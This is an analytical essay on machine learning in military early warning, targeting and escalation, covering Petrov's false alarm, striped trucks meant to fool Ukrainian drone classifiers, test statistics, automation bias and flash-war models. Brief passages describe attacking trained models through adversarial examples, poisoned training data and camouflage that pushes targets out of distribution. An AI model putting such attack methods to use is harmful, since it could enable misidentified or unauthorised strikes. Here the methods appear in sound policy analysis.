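Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, inferred a probable cause of the false alarm from the positions of the satellite and the sun. The satellite on duty, Cosmos 1382, viewed the American missile fields at a grazing angle, which Soviet designers had chosen so that the atmosphere would absorb unwanted sunlight. Near the autumn equinox, however, the satellite, the sun and a missile base in Montana lined up, and high clouds over the base could have reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors. Forden and colleagues present this as a guess, but it fits with later Soviet behaviour. The next year, the Soviet Union apparently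 assigned another satellite to watch the same fields from an angle so different that sunlight could not dazzle both satellites at once.

If this explanation is right, the five reported launches were the same error repeated, as different clouds reflected the same sunlight. Counting them as five separate pieces of evidence would have been the mistake in the bottom row of the table. The satellite added afterwards was much closer to a detector with independent errors.

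Petrov put the chance of a real attack at 50%, spoke later of "a funny feeling in my gut", and reported a malfunction. He had no better data from Montana than the computer did, but five missiles seemed to him too few for a real attack. He corrected the computer's error about what it had detected by reasoning about American intent, which depended on his assumption about American strategy. If the enemy had planned to open with a few missiles aimed at Moscow's leaders, the same reasoning would have led him to dismiss a real attack.

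The system used no machine learning, so the incident provides no estimate of how often a trained classifier would fail. A model trained on years of cloud reflections might have ignored these, but the system had only just entered service and nobody had such records. Horowitz and colleagues draw a more general lesson from the red screen, which reported a launch when the sensors had measured a flash. A display that read "flash" would have left the interpretation to Petrov, but it would have added a step when minutes mattered.

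### Unfamiliar targets and deliberate deception

A similar problem appeared in Russian-held Ukraine in June 2026, when pictures emerged of Russian military trucks with bold black-and-white stripes. Ukraine was attacking supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front with drones such as the American-made Hornet. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the stripes push the trucks "out of distribution", meaning they no longer resemble the pictures the software learned from. Engineers call this problem distribution shift.

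Humphreys's laboratory calls the underlying weakness "brittleness". UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) explains that image recognition often depends on a few specific features, so disguising those may be enough to fool the software. It might still classify the truck as a vehicle, but the score for "military truck" could fall below the threshold for attack, according to Business Standard's *Russia's plan to 'dazzle' AI drones, algorithms to protect ground systems*. Developers can retrain the software on thousands of pictures of striped trucks, but the Russians can then change the pattern, and a truck with black-and-white swirls has already appeared.

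The experts were judging from photographs, and none gave a measured loss of accuracy. Paint may have little effect on thermal cameras. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence technology initiative, said that a human always authorises a strike, and a human can easily recognise a striped truck. With the Hornet, an operator reportedly selects an object, which the software may have flagged, and the drone then attacks by itself. The stripes would mainly disrupt the flagging, and would matter more if one person had to supervise many drones.

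Developers could make the software more tolerant of odd paint, but it might then mistake civilian vehicles on the same roads for military ones. De Cubber points out that nobody would want software trained on military buses to classify school buses as military too. Ukraine may therefore have to choose between missing Russia's painted army trucks and endangering civilian vehicles.

Other evidence from the war suggests that performance depends on conditions. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that drones recognise targets at up to two kilometres in optimal conditions but at an average of one kilometre in combat. Even the combat average is more than three times the earlier range of 300 metres. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* judged that drones with machine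 learning could perform tasks they had been trained for but could not adapt to new battlefield conditions without human help.

Ukraine's developers can collect new pictures every day, but developers of nuclear warning systems would have to rely on simulated attacks, which contain only what their builders think to include. Before 1983, someone simulating American launches would probably not have thought to include sunlight reflecting off clouds near the equinox.

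*Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons* (Avin and Amadae, 2019) describes how an attacker with technical skill can design inputs, called adversarial examples, that reliably make a particular trained model give the wrong answer. At the time, researchers had studied this weakness for several years without finding a robust defence. An attacker might also tamper with the training data so that the model learns the wrong thing. The volume containing the essay, SIPRI's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2019), warns that even a simple trick played on a sensor could defeat such systems.

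In nuclear forces, Avin and Amadae worry most about peripheral equipment, such as the satellites that relay images and the simulators on which planners test strategies. Militaries guard their core command computers closely and hesitate to put machine learning in them, but they may be less careful with peripheral equipment. False information that entered through it could reach a well-protected computer and pass as genuine. Avin and Amadae concede that it is hard to trace a path from one such intrusion to an unauthorised launch.

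Drones that carry the same classifier share its weaknesses. If a pattern fools one drone in a group of a hundred, it will probably fool the rest when they see it from a similar angle. Making the drones vote before attacking adds little reliability, because their errors are not independent.

A human and a machine together may make fewer errors than either alone. Humphreys says that people are not fooled by the stripes that confuse software, while CSIS reports that software can recognise decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye. If both sources are right, human and machine errors are at least partly independent, and requiring the person and the software to agree would remove many false alarms. The benefit depends on the person examining the picture rather than just accepting the machine's answer.

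### Why intent is harder to judge than objects

All these errors concern what an object is. A government in a crisis also has to judge what its opponent intends to do, and even a perfect classifier would not settle that. Suppose a classifier correctly identifies, in satellite images, crews at an airbase loading nuclear bombs onto aircraft. The crews may be preparing to attack, preparing to retaliate if attacked, or taking part in an exercise.

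Horowitz and colleagues explain why software is poorly suited to distinguishing preparations for a first strike from precautions against one. The two may look much alike, and the opponent's leaders may not have decided yet, in which case there is no intention to detect. Analysts who write rules for a warning program do not know which signs would precede a pre-emptive nuclear attack, and a machine-learning system has no real examples to learn from. At best, it can flag unusual activity, which could also be a large exercise.

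The Soviet Union attempted the task anyway. In 1979 the KGB, the Soviet security service, started using a computer model called VRYAN, a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack". It reportedly combined 40,000 weighted pieces of military, political and economic data, and about 200 employees kept it up to date. The fullest public description is in *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers to the American president. The US government declassified the report in 2015.

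The model measured Soviet power against a fixed value of 100 for American power. Its experts thought the Soviet Union was safe at 60 and preferred 70. Below 40, they would have considered it dangerously inferior, and the KGB and military leadership would have told the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. By 1984 the Soviet score had reportedly fallen to 45.

VRYAN measured the balance of power, and its analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it became strong enough. The score could therefore have been accurate without being any evidence of American plans. The experts also chose factors they believed had decided the Second World War, which was a doubtful guide to nuclear war.

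According to Horowitz and colleagues, the inputs were also selective because intelligence officers tended to submit information that matched their leaders' fears. The model's numerical output therefore reflected those fears, and it may have impressed the leaders more because most had trained as engineers. They base this account on the Board's report, so it is not independent confirmation. The Board could not tell how much the model influenced the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, and found no sign that anyone had tied it to military plans.

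The historian Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, doubts that the project mattered at all. Using archives from former Soviet allies, he describes it as still in early development in November 1983 and for many years afterwards. The same name, without its first letter, also referred to a wider effort to collect signs of an attack. The CIA (1997) traces that effort to a Soviet intelligence alert in 1981.

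The date matters because of Able Archer 83, an exercise that November in which NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads. The Soviet Union put air units in East Germany and Poland on alert, and American officers on the scene did not raise the alert level of their own forces in response. The Board later judged that the officers had acted correctly, but on instinct.

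Accounts differ on whether Soviet leaders thought the exercise might be cover for an attack. The Board believed that some of them truly feared an American first strike in this period, and the CIA's study also judged the fears largely genuine. The National Security Archive (2018), which publishes declassified records, reads Soviet documents as evidence that senior figures feared, to varying degrees, an attack under cover of NATO's autumn exercises. Miles argues that Soviet leaders never took Able Archer for an attack. He notes that their memoirs leave it out, and that Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader in 1983, had said two years earlier that the United States was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war". These accounts may conflict less than they seem to, since leaders can fear an attack in general without believing that a particular exercise is one.

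This dispute shows another obstacle for machine learning, because a model that learns to recognise fear or hostile intent needs correctly labelled past cases. Historians with access to archives still disagree about how to label this one. American intelligence concluded firmly in 1984 that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war, but six years later the Board rejected that conclusion as overconfident.

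The Board wanted analysts to weigh each explanation by both its likelihood and the harm that wrongly rejecting it would cause. This is the reasoning behind the threshold formula. Even if Soviet alarm was probably propaganda, mistaking real fear for propaganda could have led the United States to hold more provocative exercises.

VRYAN, like Petrov's satellites, did not use machine learning; people chose its weights. A modern system could learn the weights itself from enough cases, but those cases do not exist, and it would still rely on the same slanted reports. VRYAN does show that governments want such a tool even without a sound way to build one. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are now racing to add AI to nuclear command and control so that they can process more information faster.

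### How better detection could help

Horowitz and colleagues describe at length the dangers of using more automation in warning, but they also make a serious case for it. They argue that it could reduce false alarms and search far more data than human analysts can. If it helped leaders see that a rival was not preparing an attack, those leaders would have less reason to strike first. Horowitz and colleagues admit that many of these benefits are speculative.

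The arithmetic supports them up to a point. If engineers cut the single detector's false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.001%, about half its alarms would be real instead of one in a hundred. Combining different kinds of measurement can also help. Euromaidan Press reports that, according to Ukrainian officials, their drones compare an object's shape, surface texture and heat to tell equipment from decoys. The officials give no error rate, but the principle is sound, because paint can change a truck's appearance without changing the heat of its engine.

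Experience also improved Russia's satellite warning. Forden and colleagues write that by 2000 engineers had changed its hardware and software to filter out rare reflections, and had collected more than 15 years of data on natural events that could resemble a launch. These improvements help the system recognise objects, for which harmless examples are plentiful, but do little to help it judge intent.

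Earlier warning can also give leaders time to check. The satellites that caused Petrov's false alarm were meant to double the warning time, which allowed the alert to be compared with radar data. If the five missiles had been real, their warheads would have come into view of Soviet radars about 15 minutes after the satellite alert. The radars would not have detected the sunlit clouds over Montana that had caused it.

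## How reliability is shown, and when people trust a machine too much

Reliability is a rate of failure under stated conditions. A developer might show, for example, that a drone misidentifies one object in 10,000 when flying by day in clear weather over open country. The same drone could fail far more often in fog or over a city, and a test in clear weather cannot measure how much more often.

### How many tests are enough

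A weapon that makes every decision correctly in a test may still have a weakness, because a system that fails rarely can pass a short test by luck. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance that it gets all *n* decisions right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any failure rate that would make a perfect result less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives a *p* of about 3/*n*. So 300 trials without a failure rule out a failure rate above about 1%, and it takes about 30,000 to rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000. If the weapon fails once, ruling out that same rate takes about 47,000 trials in total.

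Even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 may be too high for a large force. If 1,000 weapons each make ten decisions a day, together they make 10,000. The table shows how many of those decisions would be wrong if the true failure rate were the highest the test allows.

| Clean trials | Highest failure rate the test allows | Wrong decisions across the force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100 a day |
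| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 a day |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 a day |
| About 11 million | 1 in 3.65 million | 1 a year |

The true rate could be much lower, and many wrong decisions would be harmless. But the errors would probably come in clusters. A force whose weapons all run the same software could go weeks without an error and then make dozens in an hour when it encountered a situation the software handled wrongly.

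The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. A developer who takes 30,000 video frames from a few flights over one range on one afternoon has far fewer than 30,000 independent trials, because each frame looks much like the one before.

The trials must also include the situations in which a failure would do harm. To show that a drone rarely attacks civilian vehicles, developers have to test it on civilian vehicles. If 27,000 of the 30,000 test objects were tanks, only the other 3,000 trials would provide evidence about wrongful attacks, and a perfect score would rule out only rates above 1 in 1,000. If 300 of those 3,000 trials took place in snow, the upper limit on the rate of wrongful attacks in snow would be 1 in 100, and the results would set no limit for conditions that nobody tested.

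### Why test results go out of date

A software update creates a system that nobody has tested. Developers can repeat old tests on the new version and reasonably argue that most of the code is unchanged. That argument is weaker for a neural network, because retraining it on new pictures can change how it classifies objects unrelated to the update. A drone maker that retrains its classifier every month would need to run 30,000 failure-free trials each time to keep claiming a failure rate below 1 in 10,000.

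At 20 live flights a day, 30,000 trials would take more than four years. Only simulation makes that many trials practical, but simulations don't capture everything that happens in live flight.

Test results are also weaker evidence of reliability against an enemy, because a test estimates how often a system fails across scenes the testers chose, while an enemy looks for scenes in which it fails. If a classifier goes wrong in one scene in 10,000 and the enemy learns to reproduce that scene, the failure rate in battle could approach 100%. Russia tried to do this with striped trucks. Each time Ukraine's developers retrain their software in response, they have to start its test record again.

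Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, concludes that reliability and past performance are not sufficient standards for AI in command systems, which are probabilistic and often cannot be inspected. He proposes assessing whether a system fits its environment well enough to support sound judgment. This is a sensible response to changing conditions, but a commander deciding whether a system fits a particular front still needs to know how often it fails there.

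### How armed forces test now

Militaries usually test a weapon in two stages. Developmental tests check whether it meets its specification, and operational tests check whether ordinary troops can use it successfully in realistic conditions. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for tests against an enemy that adapts, and for repeat tests after software changes.

An independent Pentagon office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees the operational testing of major American weapons and reports to Congress. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous size. The cut leaves fewer outsiders to notice when a test was too easy, though it does not show that any particular weapon went untested, because the armed services run most of the tests themselves. The Pentagon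 requested $13.4 billion for autonomy in 2026, according to an analysis by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, described in Futurism's *The Military's AI Fever Is Leading Into Disaster, Critics Say*. The center warned that the rush to field untested AI could produce unsafe systems.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive does not cover programs that only advise people. The blog post *AI at War* reports that Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan of the Center for Strategic and International Studies argue that the Pentagon has no systematic way to benchmark AI.

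The US Air Force tested six AI tools that draft plans for commanders, and an official involved told Breaking Defense (2026) that none was ready for operational use. The tools performed only one of the 13 steps needed to turn an idea into an executable plan.

Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, is more optimistic about testing in general. He argues that militaries want their systems to work, test them strictly, and hesitate to adopt AI in critical roles because they find it hard to validate. That caution is most plausible for nuclear forces in peacetime. An army losing trucks or territory every day has more reason to field a drone before testing it fully and learn from its failures.

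### When people stop checking

A human who reviews a machine's decisions could make up for limited testing. If the reviewer caught nine errors in ten, a force whose machines made one wrong decision a day would carry out only one every ten days. This works only if the reviewer keeps checking.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and stop checking it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated it in a 1999 experiment that Horowitz quotes. Participants who performed a monitoring task alone did better than those who had a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. People with the aid missed events when it failed to alert them (errors of omission) and followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and other indicators that were always right (errors of commission).

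More reliable machines can make this worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made significantly more errors of this kind with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Suppose a machine errs once in 1,000 decisions and its operator catches nine errors in ten, so that one decision in 10,000 goes wrong. If engineers then make the machine ten times as reliable, but the operator stops checking because errors are now so rare, one decision in 10,000 still goes wrong.

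The best-known military case involves the American Patriot air-defence batteries in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They shot down a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing three aircrew. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to failures in the automated tracking and in the equipment that tells friendly aircraft from enemy missiles. The operators did not correct these errors, and established practice favoured leaving the system on its automatic settings.

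Horowitz later presented the shootdowns as an example of automation bias, caused by false confidence in the identification system. The earlier account also allows another explanation, that the crews were following procedures that required them to rely on the automatic settings. Kahn and colleagues distinguish such errors from automation bias and attribute them to senior officers' decisions. Training individual operators to be more sceptical would do little to prevent them.

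People can also trust a machine too little, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. A rule telling operators to be suspicious of computers would not have prevented the shootdown.

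### Who trusts too much, and who too little

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries to see how knowledge of AI affects trust in it. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

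People with the least background in AI changed about 20% of their answers after AI advice. The figure rose to 25% for people with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

The result is weaker evidence of overtrust than it seems, because the percentages include people who changed their answers to follow correct advice, which is not a mistake. The peak is also close to the average score for AI background, so the people most inclined to follow the machine were fairly typical members of the public. Only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both questions about AI correctly, so few people were at the top of the scale.

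Kahn, Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier sample. They separated right advice from wrong and used only the easier trials, in which participants could check the answer themselves. Across all these trials, including those in which the advice was correct, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% and the public in 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and skill at the task.

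The cadets also paid attention to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" and in 4.6% when testing was still under way. The level of testing made almost no difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the cadets' better judgment, but they did not test that. The cadets were also much better at the task, scoring 77% in practice against the public's 52%. The public did barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice.

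Both groups apparently rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would suggest that distrust was a bigger problem than overtrust, but that figure may be too high. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, yet their total of 516 is close to the expected number of trials with AI advice of any kind. The 236 cadets each did five easy trials, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, which would give about 524 such trials. If the count did include all of them, many of the supposed rejections came from people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it.

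*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, provides stronger evidence of distrust. In two experiments, 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting system. They tended to distrust the software, especially when a strike could cause heavy collateral damage. They distrusted it less when it explained its recommendations, according to the abstract, which the security specialist Bruce Schneier reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (2026).

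These results are hard to reconcile with press reports from Gaza that Israeli operators approved some of Lavender's suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think these reports are probably wrong, and attribute the pattern of strikes to the level of confidence that commanders accepted. The discrepancy may also arise because people are more careful when researchers are watching.

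The role given to the software may matter as much as the user's background. According to his university, VCU, Christopher Whyte ran large crisis simulations with military and policy professionals. Participants hesitated, felt less certain and asked for more intelligence when an AI had authority to decide, but behaved much as they would in a traditional crisis when it was only a tactical aid. If that pattern holds outside the simulations, leaders may examine an autonomous weapon closely and give much less thought to the advisory program that chose its targets.

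Overtrust would be most dangerous in an officer who has watched a warning system perform correctly for years, and none of these experiments reproduces that situation. The aircraft task lasted ten rounds, and the advice was right only about half the time, so participants had far less reason to stop checking it.

### Does trust improve with experience?

Horowitz suggests that trust in a new technology passes through three stages. In the first, enthusiasm exceeds performance and people trust the machine too much. Accidents or disappointments then create a trust gap, in which people remain wary even as the technology improves. In the third stage, which he calls calibration, people learn from experience what to expect of the technology. He expects AI to pose the greatest danger to strategic stability in the first stage, when a military might rely too heavily on automated warning.

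The trust gap has precedents. During the American Civil War, leading Union generals preferred muzzle-loading rifles even though better breech-loading and repeating rifles were already mature. More recently, soldiers in a survey preferred air support from crewed aircraft to support from drones with identical capabilities. In nuclear warning, such distrust could lead officers to ignore a system that had correctly identified a false alarm. Horowitz adds that a little excess distrust might still help guard against automation bias.

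He describes the model as notional and acknowledges that some technologies, such as DVD players, never went through a hype cycle. Accidents can also make organisations abandon a technology, so progress towards calibration may stall or reverse. Individuals differ too, and greater knowledge may let some avoid the first stage. These exceptions make the model hard to test. If cadets are well calibrated while Israeli officers distrust their software, a supporter can say the two groups have reached different stages.

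The third stage, in which trust becomes calibrated, is the most doubtful. In their 2023 paper, Horowitz and Kahn said the same cycle ends with people becoming overconfident again, though more stably, once a technology is mature and effective. Lyell and Coiera's finding supports this earlier version, because steady accuracy encourages people to stop checking. The Patriot case also supports it, since the system had been in service for nearly two decades when it shot down the two aircraft.

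Calibration also requires feedback. A Ukrainian drone operator can see within minutes whether the software picked the right vehicle, and gets many chances to learn. An officer at a nuclear warning centre may see occasional false alarms but will almost certainly never see a real attack, and so cannot learn from experience how often the system would miss one. Frequent updates make learning harder for both because the machine's behaviour keeps changing. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, recommends that the US military learn from companies that use customers' experience to improve autonomous products. This would probably improve the software, but users would have to adjust their trust after each improvement.

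### When the human and the machine rely on the same data

A careful human reviewer can still fail if the reviewer and the machine both rely on wrong information. Concern about AI-supported targeting grew during the 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel, after an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. Arab News reports at least 168 deaths, most of them children, while Futurism reports that more than 175 students and staff died. The United States used AI tools extensively in the campaign but has not disclosed whether it used them for this strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said humans always make the final decision about what to attack.

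Even software that works exactly as designed could recommend a strike on a school. If it uses an old record that lists the building as military, it will present the building as a valid target, and an officer who checks the recommendation against that record will find that they agree. An independent check requires another source, such as a recent photograph, and takes time. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that critics at a Washington hearing in September warned that AI may produce targets faster than people can authenticate them. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Synthesized Command & Control*, add that by the time a person is asked to approve a strike, algorithms may already have made many of the choices that led to it.

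In a less deadly case in spring 2026, an AI-assisted American intelligence report wrongly flagged a Chinese ship as carrying parts related to nuclear weapons, and US forces nearly boarded it. *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'*, an article in the conservative outlet The Western Journal, attributes this account to the Pentagon. Justin Lynch of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group, said that an analyst had apparently used a chatbot to help write the report. The chatbot controlled no weapon, but its error nearly led the United States to confront another nuclear power.

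## How one error can become an exchange of fire

American forces did not board the Chinese ship, so China never had to decide how to respond to the chatbot's error. Once a weapon acts on an error, the other side must choose a response, and it may have left part of that choice to software too.

### From a mistaken shot to a return of fire

Suppose two rival states, A and B, patrol a disputed strait with armed, uncrewed boats. One of A's boats mistakes one of B's for an attacker and launches a small drone at it. An operator who is watching can cancel the attack until the drone hits. Some Ukrainian drones steer themselves for the last 500 metres, which takes 18 seconds at 100 kilometres an hour. An operator who reacts too late to stop the drone can still recall A's other boats, which run the same software and could make the same mistake.

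At first, B's officers may know only that a boat has stopped transmitting, which could mean an attack, jamming, a collision or a breakdown. Their uncertainty can be useful because it gives them a reason to check other sensors or telephone the other side before responding. They lose that chance if B has programmed its remaining boats to treat a nearby explosion as an attack.

B's return fire may also be automatic. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, point out that some defensive weapons can already fire automatically at the source of incoming fire. If B's boats were set to do this, they would fire at A's vessel before anyone had asked whether A meant to attack. B could create a pause by letting the software destroy incoming weapons but requiring an officer's approval to attack whatever launched them.

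When B's shot lands, A's officers may not know that their own boat started the fight. They see an attack on their vessel, and if their boats also return fire automatically, B soon comes under attack again. A could discover its mistake by checking the boat's records, but that takes longer than firing another shot. By then, each government may believe that the other fired first. The opening shot was accidental escalation. The later shots are closer to inadvertent escalation, because the weapons are responding to an attack as their owners intended, but both owners have misread the situation.

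### The flash-war argument

In his 2018 Foreign Policy article *A Million Mistakes a Second*, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, warned of a "flash war", a conflict that accelerates beyond human control because machines on both sides react to each other faster than people can intervene. His argument relies on the speed of the weapons, the unpredictable ways the two sides' software may interact, and the pressure on each state to automate because its rival might.

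Altmann and Sauer imagine two swarms of armed drones close together during a crisis. A human decision might take a few minutes of thought, plus a few seconds of communication delay. A state that waited that long could lose its swarm if the other attacked, so it has a reason to let software evade or counterattack within a split second. The software might then react to a sudden manoeuvre, a malfunction or sunlight that looked like a rocket's flame.

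During the Cold War, missiles and bombers took long enough to arrive that people could check whether a nuclear alarm was false. In one case, they discovered that someone had fed a training tape into the warning system. Altmann and Sauer fear that autonomous weapons will remove this time for checking from conventional conflicts, where it has also been a safeguard.

Interaction is a separate problem, because two programs can each work as intended and still produce a result that neither owner wants. Altmann and Sauer's most harmless example is from Amazon in 2011, when two booksellers' pricing programs raised the price of an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million. One program set its price just below the other's, and the other set its own about 27% above the first. Neither rule was absurd by itself, but together they raised both prices by about a quarter in every round. Either seller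 could have found the problem by looking at the other's prices. Armed forces, however, keep their software secret, so neither side can test how its weapons would interact with the other's real ones.

The pressure to automate comes from what political scientists call the security dilemma, in which a state makes itself safer in ways that make others less safe. Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, said in 2016 that the United States would delegate lethal authority only for tasks that require faster-than-human reactions, such as electronic warfare. But he conceded that a rival more willing to delegate might force it to reconsider. As Scharre recounts in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Work also asked how the country would respond if enemy machines could make faster decisions, "even if they're bad." If both sides automate in response, neither gains a speed advantage,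 and both have less control.

Scharre does not call this an arms race, a term scholars usually reserve for abnormally rapid growth in military spending. AI research made up only about 0.7% of the American defence budget in 2020. Spending has since grown, but the security dilemma does not depend on how much states spend, because switching an existing weapon to automatic fire may cost nothing.

Competition could also make the first error more likely, because a state in a hurry may cut its tests short. Scharre gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 service members. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, so the case shows that militaries sometimes skip tests even without a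 rival.

In his 2019 article "When Speed Kills", Horowitz made a related argument about two features of autonomous weapons, faster operation and reduced human control (GovAI, *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*). He told a seminar summarised in NTI's *Risky Business* that speed can make a state lose sooner as well as win sooner. A government that fears a very quick defeat has a reason to let its forces act before it understands what is happening.

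In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz adds that the same fear could lead a nuclear power to plan to launch on warning or to give commanders advance authority to fire. Haste also encourages quick, intuitive thinking, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1, when a nuclear decision needs the slower, more deliberate System 2.

Horowitz gives another reason to doubt this, besides leaders' reluctance to give up control. Nuclear powers already plan for a conventional war going badly, so a rapid defeat would not necessarily surprise them or undermine their nuclear deterrent. He sees a complication where conventional and nuclear forces share command systems, because an attack meant to disable only the conventional forces could also threaten the nuclear ones.

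CNA, an American research organisation, argues in *AI and Autonomy in War* that many common fears about autonomous weapons overlook how armed forces use weapons, as one part of a larger process with other controls. It judged the resulting risk to civilians and friendly troops to be low. The argument is a fair criticism of scenarios in which a lone drone starts a war, but it is less persuasive for a crisis in which both governments have loosened those controls because each fears reacting too slowly.

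### The stock market crash of 2010

Scharre, Altmann and Sauer all compare a flash war to the "flash crash" on American stock markets. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of leading shares fell almost 1,000 points, about 9%, and recovered much of the loss within minutes. A fund had used an automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, without regard to price. High-speed trading programs bought many of these contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other, as the price fell. An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange then halted trading in the contracts for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

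The crash is good evidence that programs from different owners can interact badly at high speed. It also suggests that a very short pause can break the cycle. But the pause worked because it applied to every trader at once. All the orders for these contracts passed through one exchange, and regulators could require exchanges to install safeguards.

States have no such referee. A could program its boats to stop after three shots until an officer renewed their permission to fire. If B's boats had no similar limit, A's would sit idle under fire, and A's commanders would have a strong reason to remove the limit before the next crisis. Altmann and Sauer likewise argue that international politics has no overarching authority to enforce shared rules.

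An attack also cannot be cancelled afterwards, as a trade can. After the flash crash, exchanges cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. A government that sinks a ship by mistake can apologise and pay compensation, but it cannot reverse the deaths of the crew.

In another respect, the comparison makes war look faster than it is. A sell order takes effect almost instantly, but a weapon has to travel. A propeller-driven drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour needs nearly three hours to reach a target 500 kilometres away, so even if software launched it immediately, leaders on both sides would have time to talk. Weapons also run out. A flash war is therefore most plausible where forces are already close together, as in Altmann and Sauer's example of two swarms, or where attacks travel as signals, as in electronic and cyber warfare.

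In cyber warfare, states have already shown interest in automatic responses. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) cites MonsterMind, a system that, according to a 2014 leak, the US National Security Agency was developing to detect and block cyberattacks by itself. Blocking an attack need not provoke anyone, but a program that struck back could hit the wrong country, because attackers often work through computers abroad.

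### How quickly a chain of answers can grow

A simple model shows why the size of an exchange depends so heavily on how readily each side answers. The model is only illustrative, since nobody has measured its numbers for real weapons. Let *m* be the average number of automated answers that each engagement provokes. One mistaken engagement leads to *m* answers on average, those lead to *m*² more, and so on. The expected total, including the original mistake, is

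1 + *m* + *m*² + *m*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *m*), as long as *m* is below 1.

When *m* is 0.5, an error leads to an average of two engagements, counting the error itself. The average rises to ten when *m* is 0.9 and to a hundred when it is 0.99. When *m* is 1 or more, the expected total is infinite.

Even then, many errors would not lead to a sustained exchange. Suppose each engagement has a 60% chance of provoking two responses and a 40% chance of provoking none, so that *m* is 1.2. Two chains in three would die out, usually after a few shots. The rest would keep growing until something outside the model stopped them, such as a ceasefire or a shortage of ammunition. A government could therefore see several incidents end harmlessly and wrongly conclude that its weapons were on safe settings.

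Human approval lowers *m* if people sometimes refuse. In the table, *m* is 1.2 on both sides before anyone reviews an answer.

| Who reviews the answers | *m* on each side | Expected engagements per error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 1.2 and 1.2 | no finite number |
| Officers on one side, who approve half | 0.6 and 1.2 | about 6 or 8 |
| Officers on both sides, who approve half | 0.6 and 0.6 | 2.5 |
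| Officers on both sides, who approve 95% | 1.14 and 1.14 | no finite number |

If only one side has review, the total is about six when the other side made the original error and about eight when the reviewing side made it. The chain stays limited because it passes through both sides in turn, so its growth depends on the product of their values of *m*, and 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72, which is below 1. In this model, one state can prevent a runaway exchange without its rival's cooperation. However, its officers may also refuse to answer some attacks that the rival intended, which could weaken deterrence.

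In the bottom row, officers approve nearly everything, as people with automation bias might. They are still formally in the loop but barely change *m*. Requiring approval can also slow the exchange, an effect the model leaves out and one that may matter more than the number of refusals. Governments have many chances to negotiate if ten engagements are spread over a week, but none if all ten happen within a minute.

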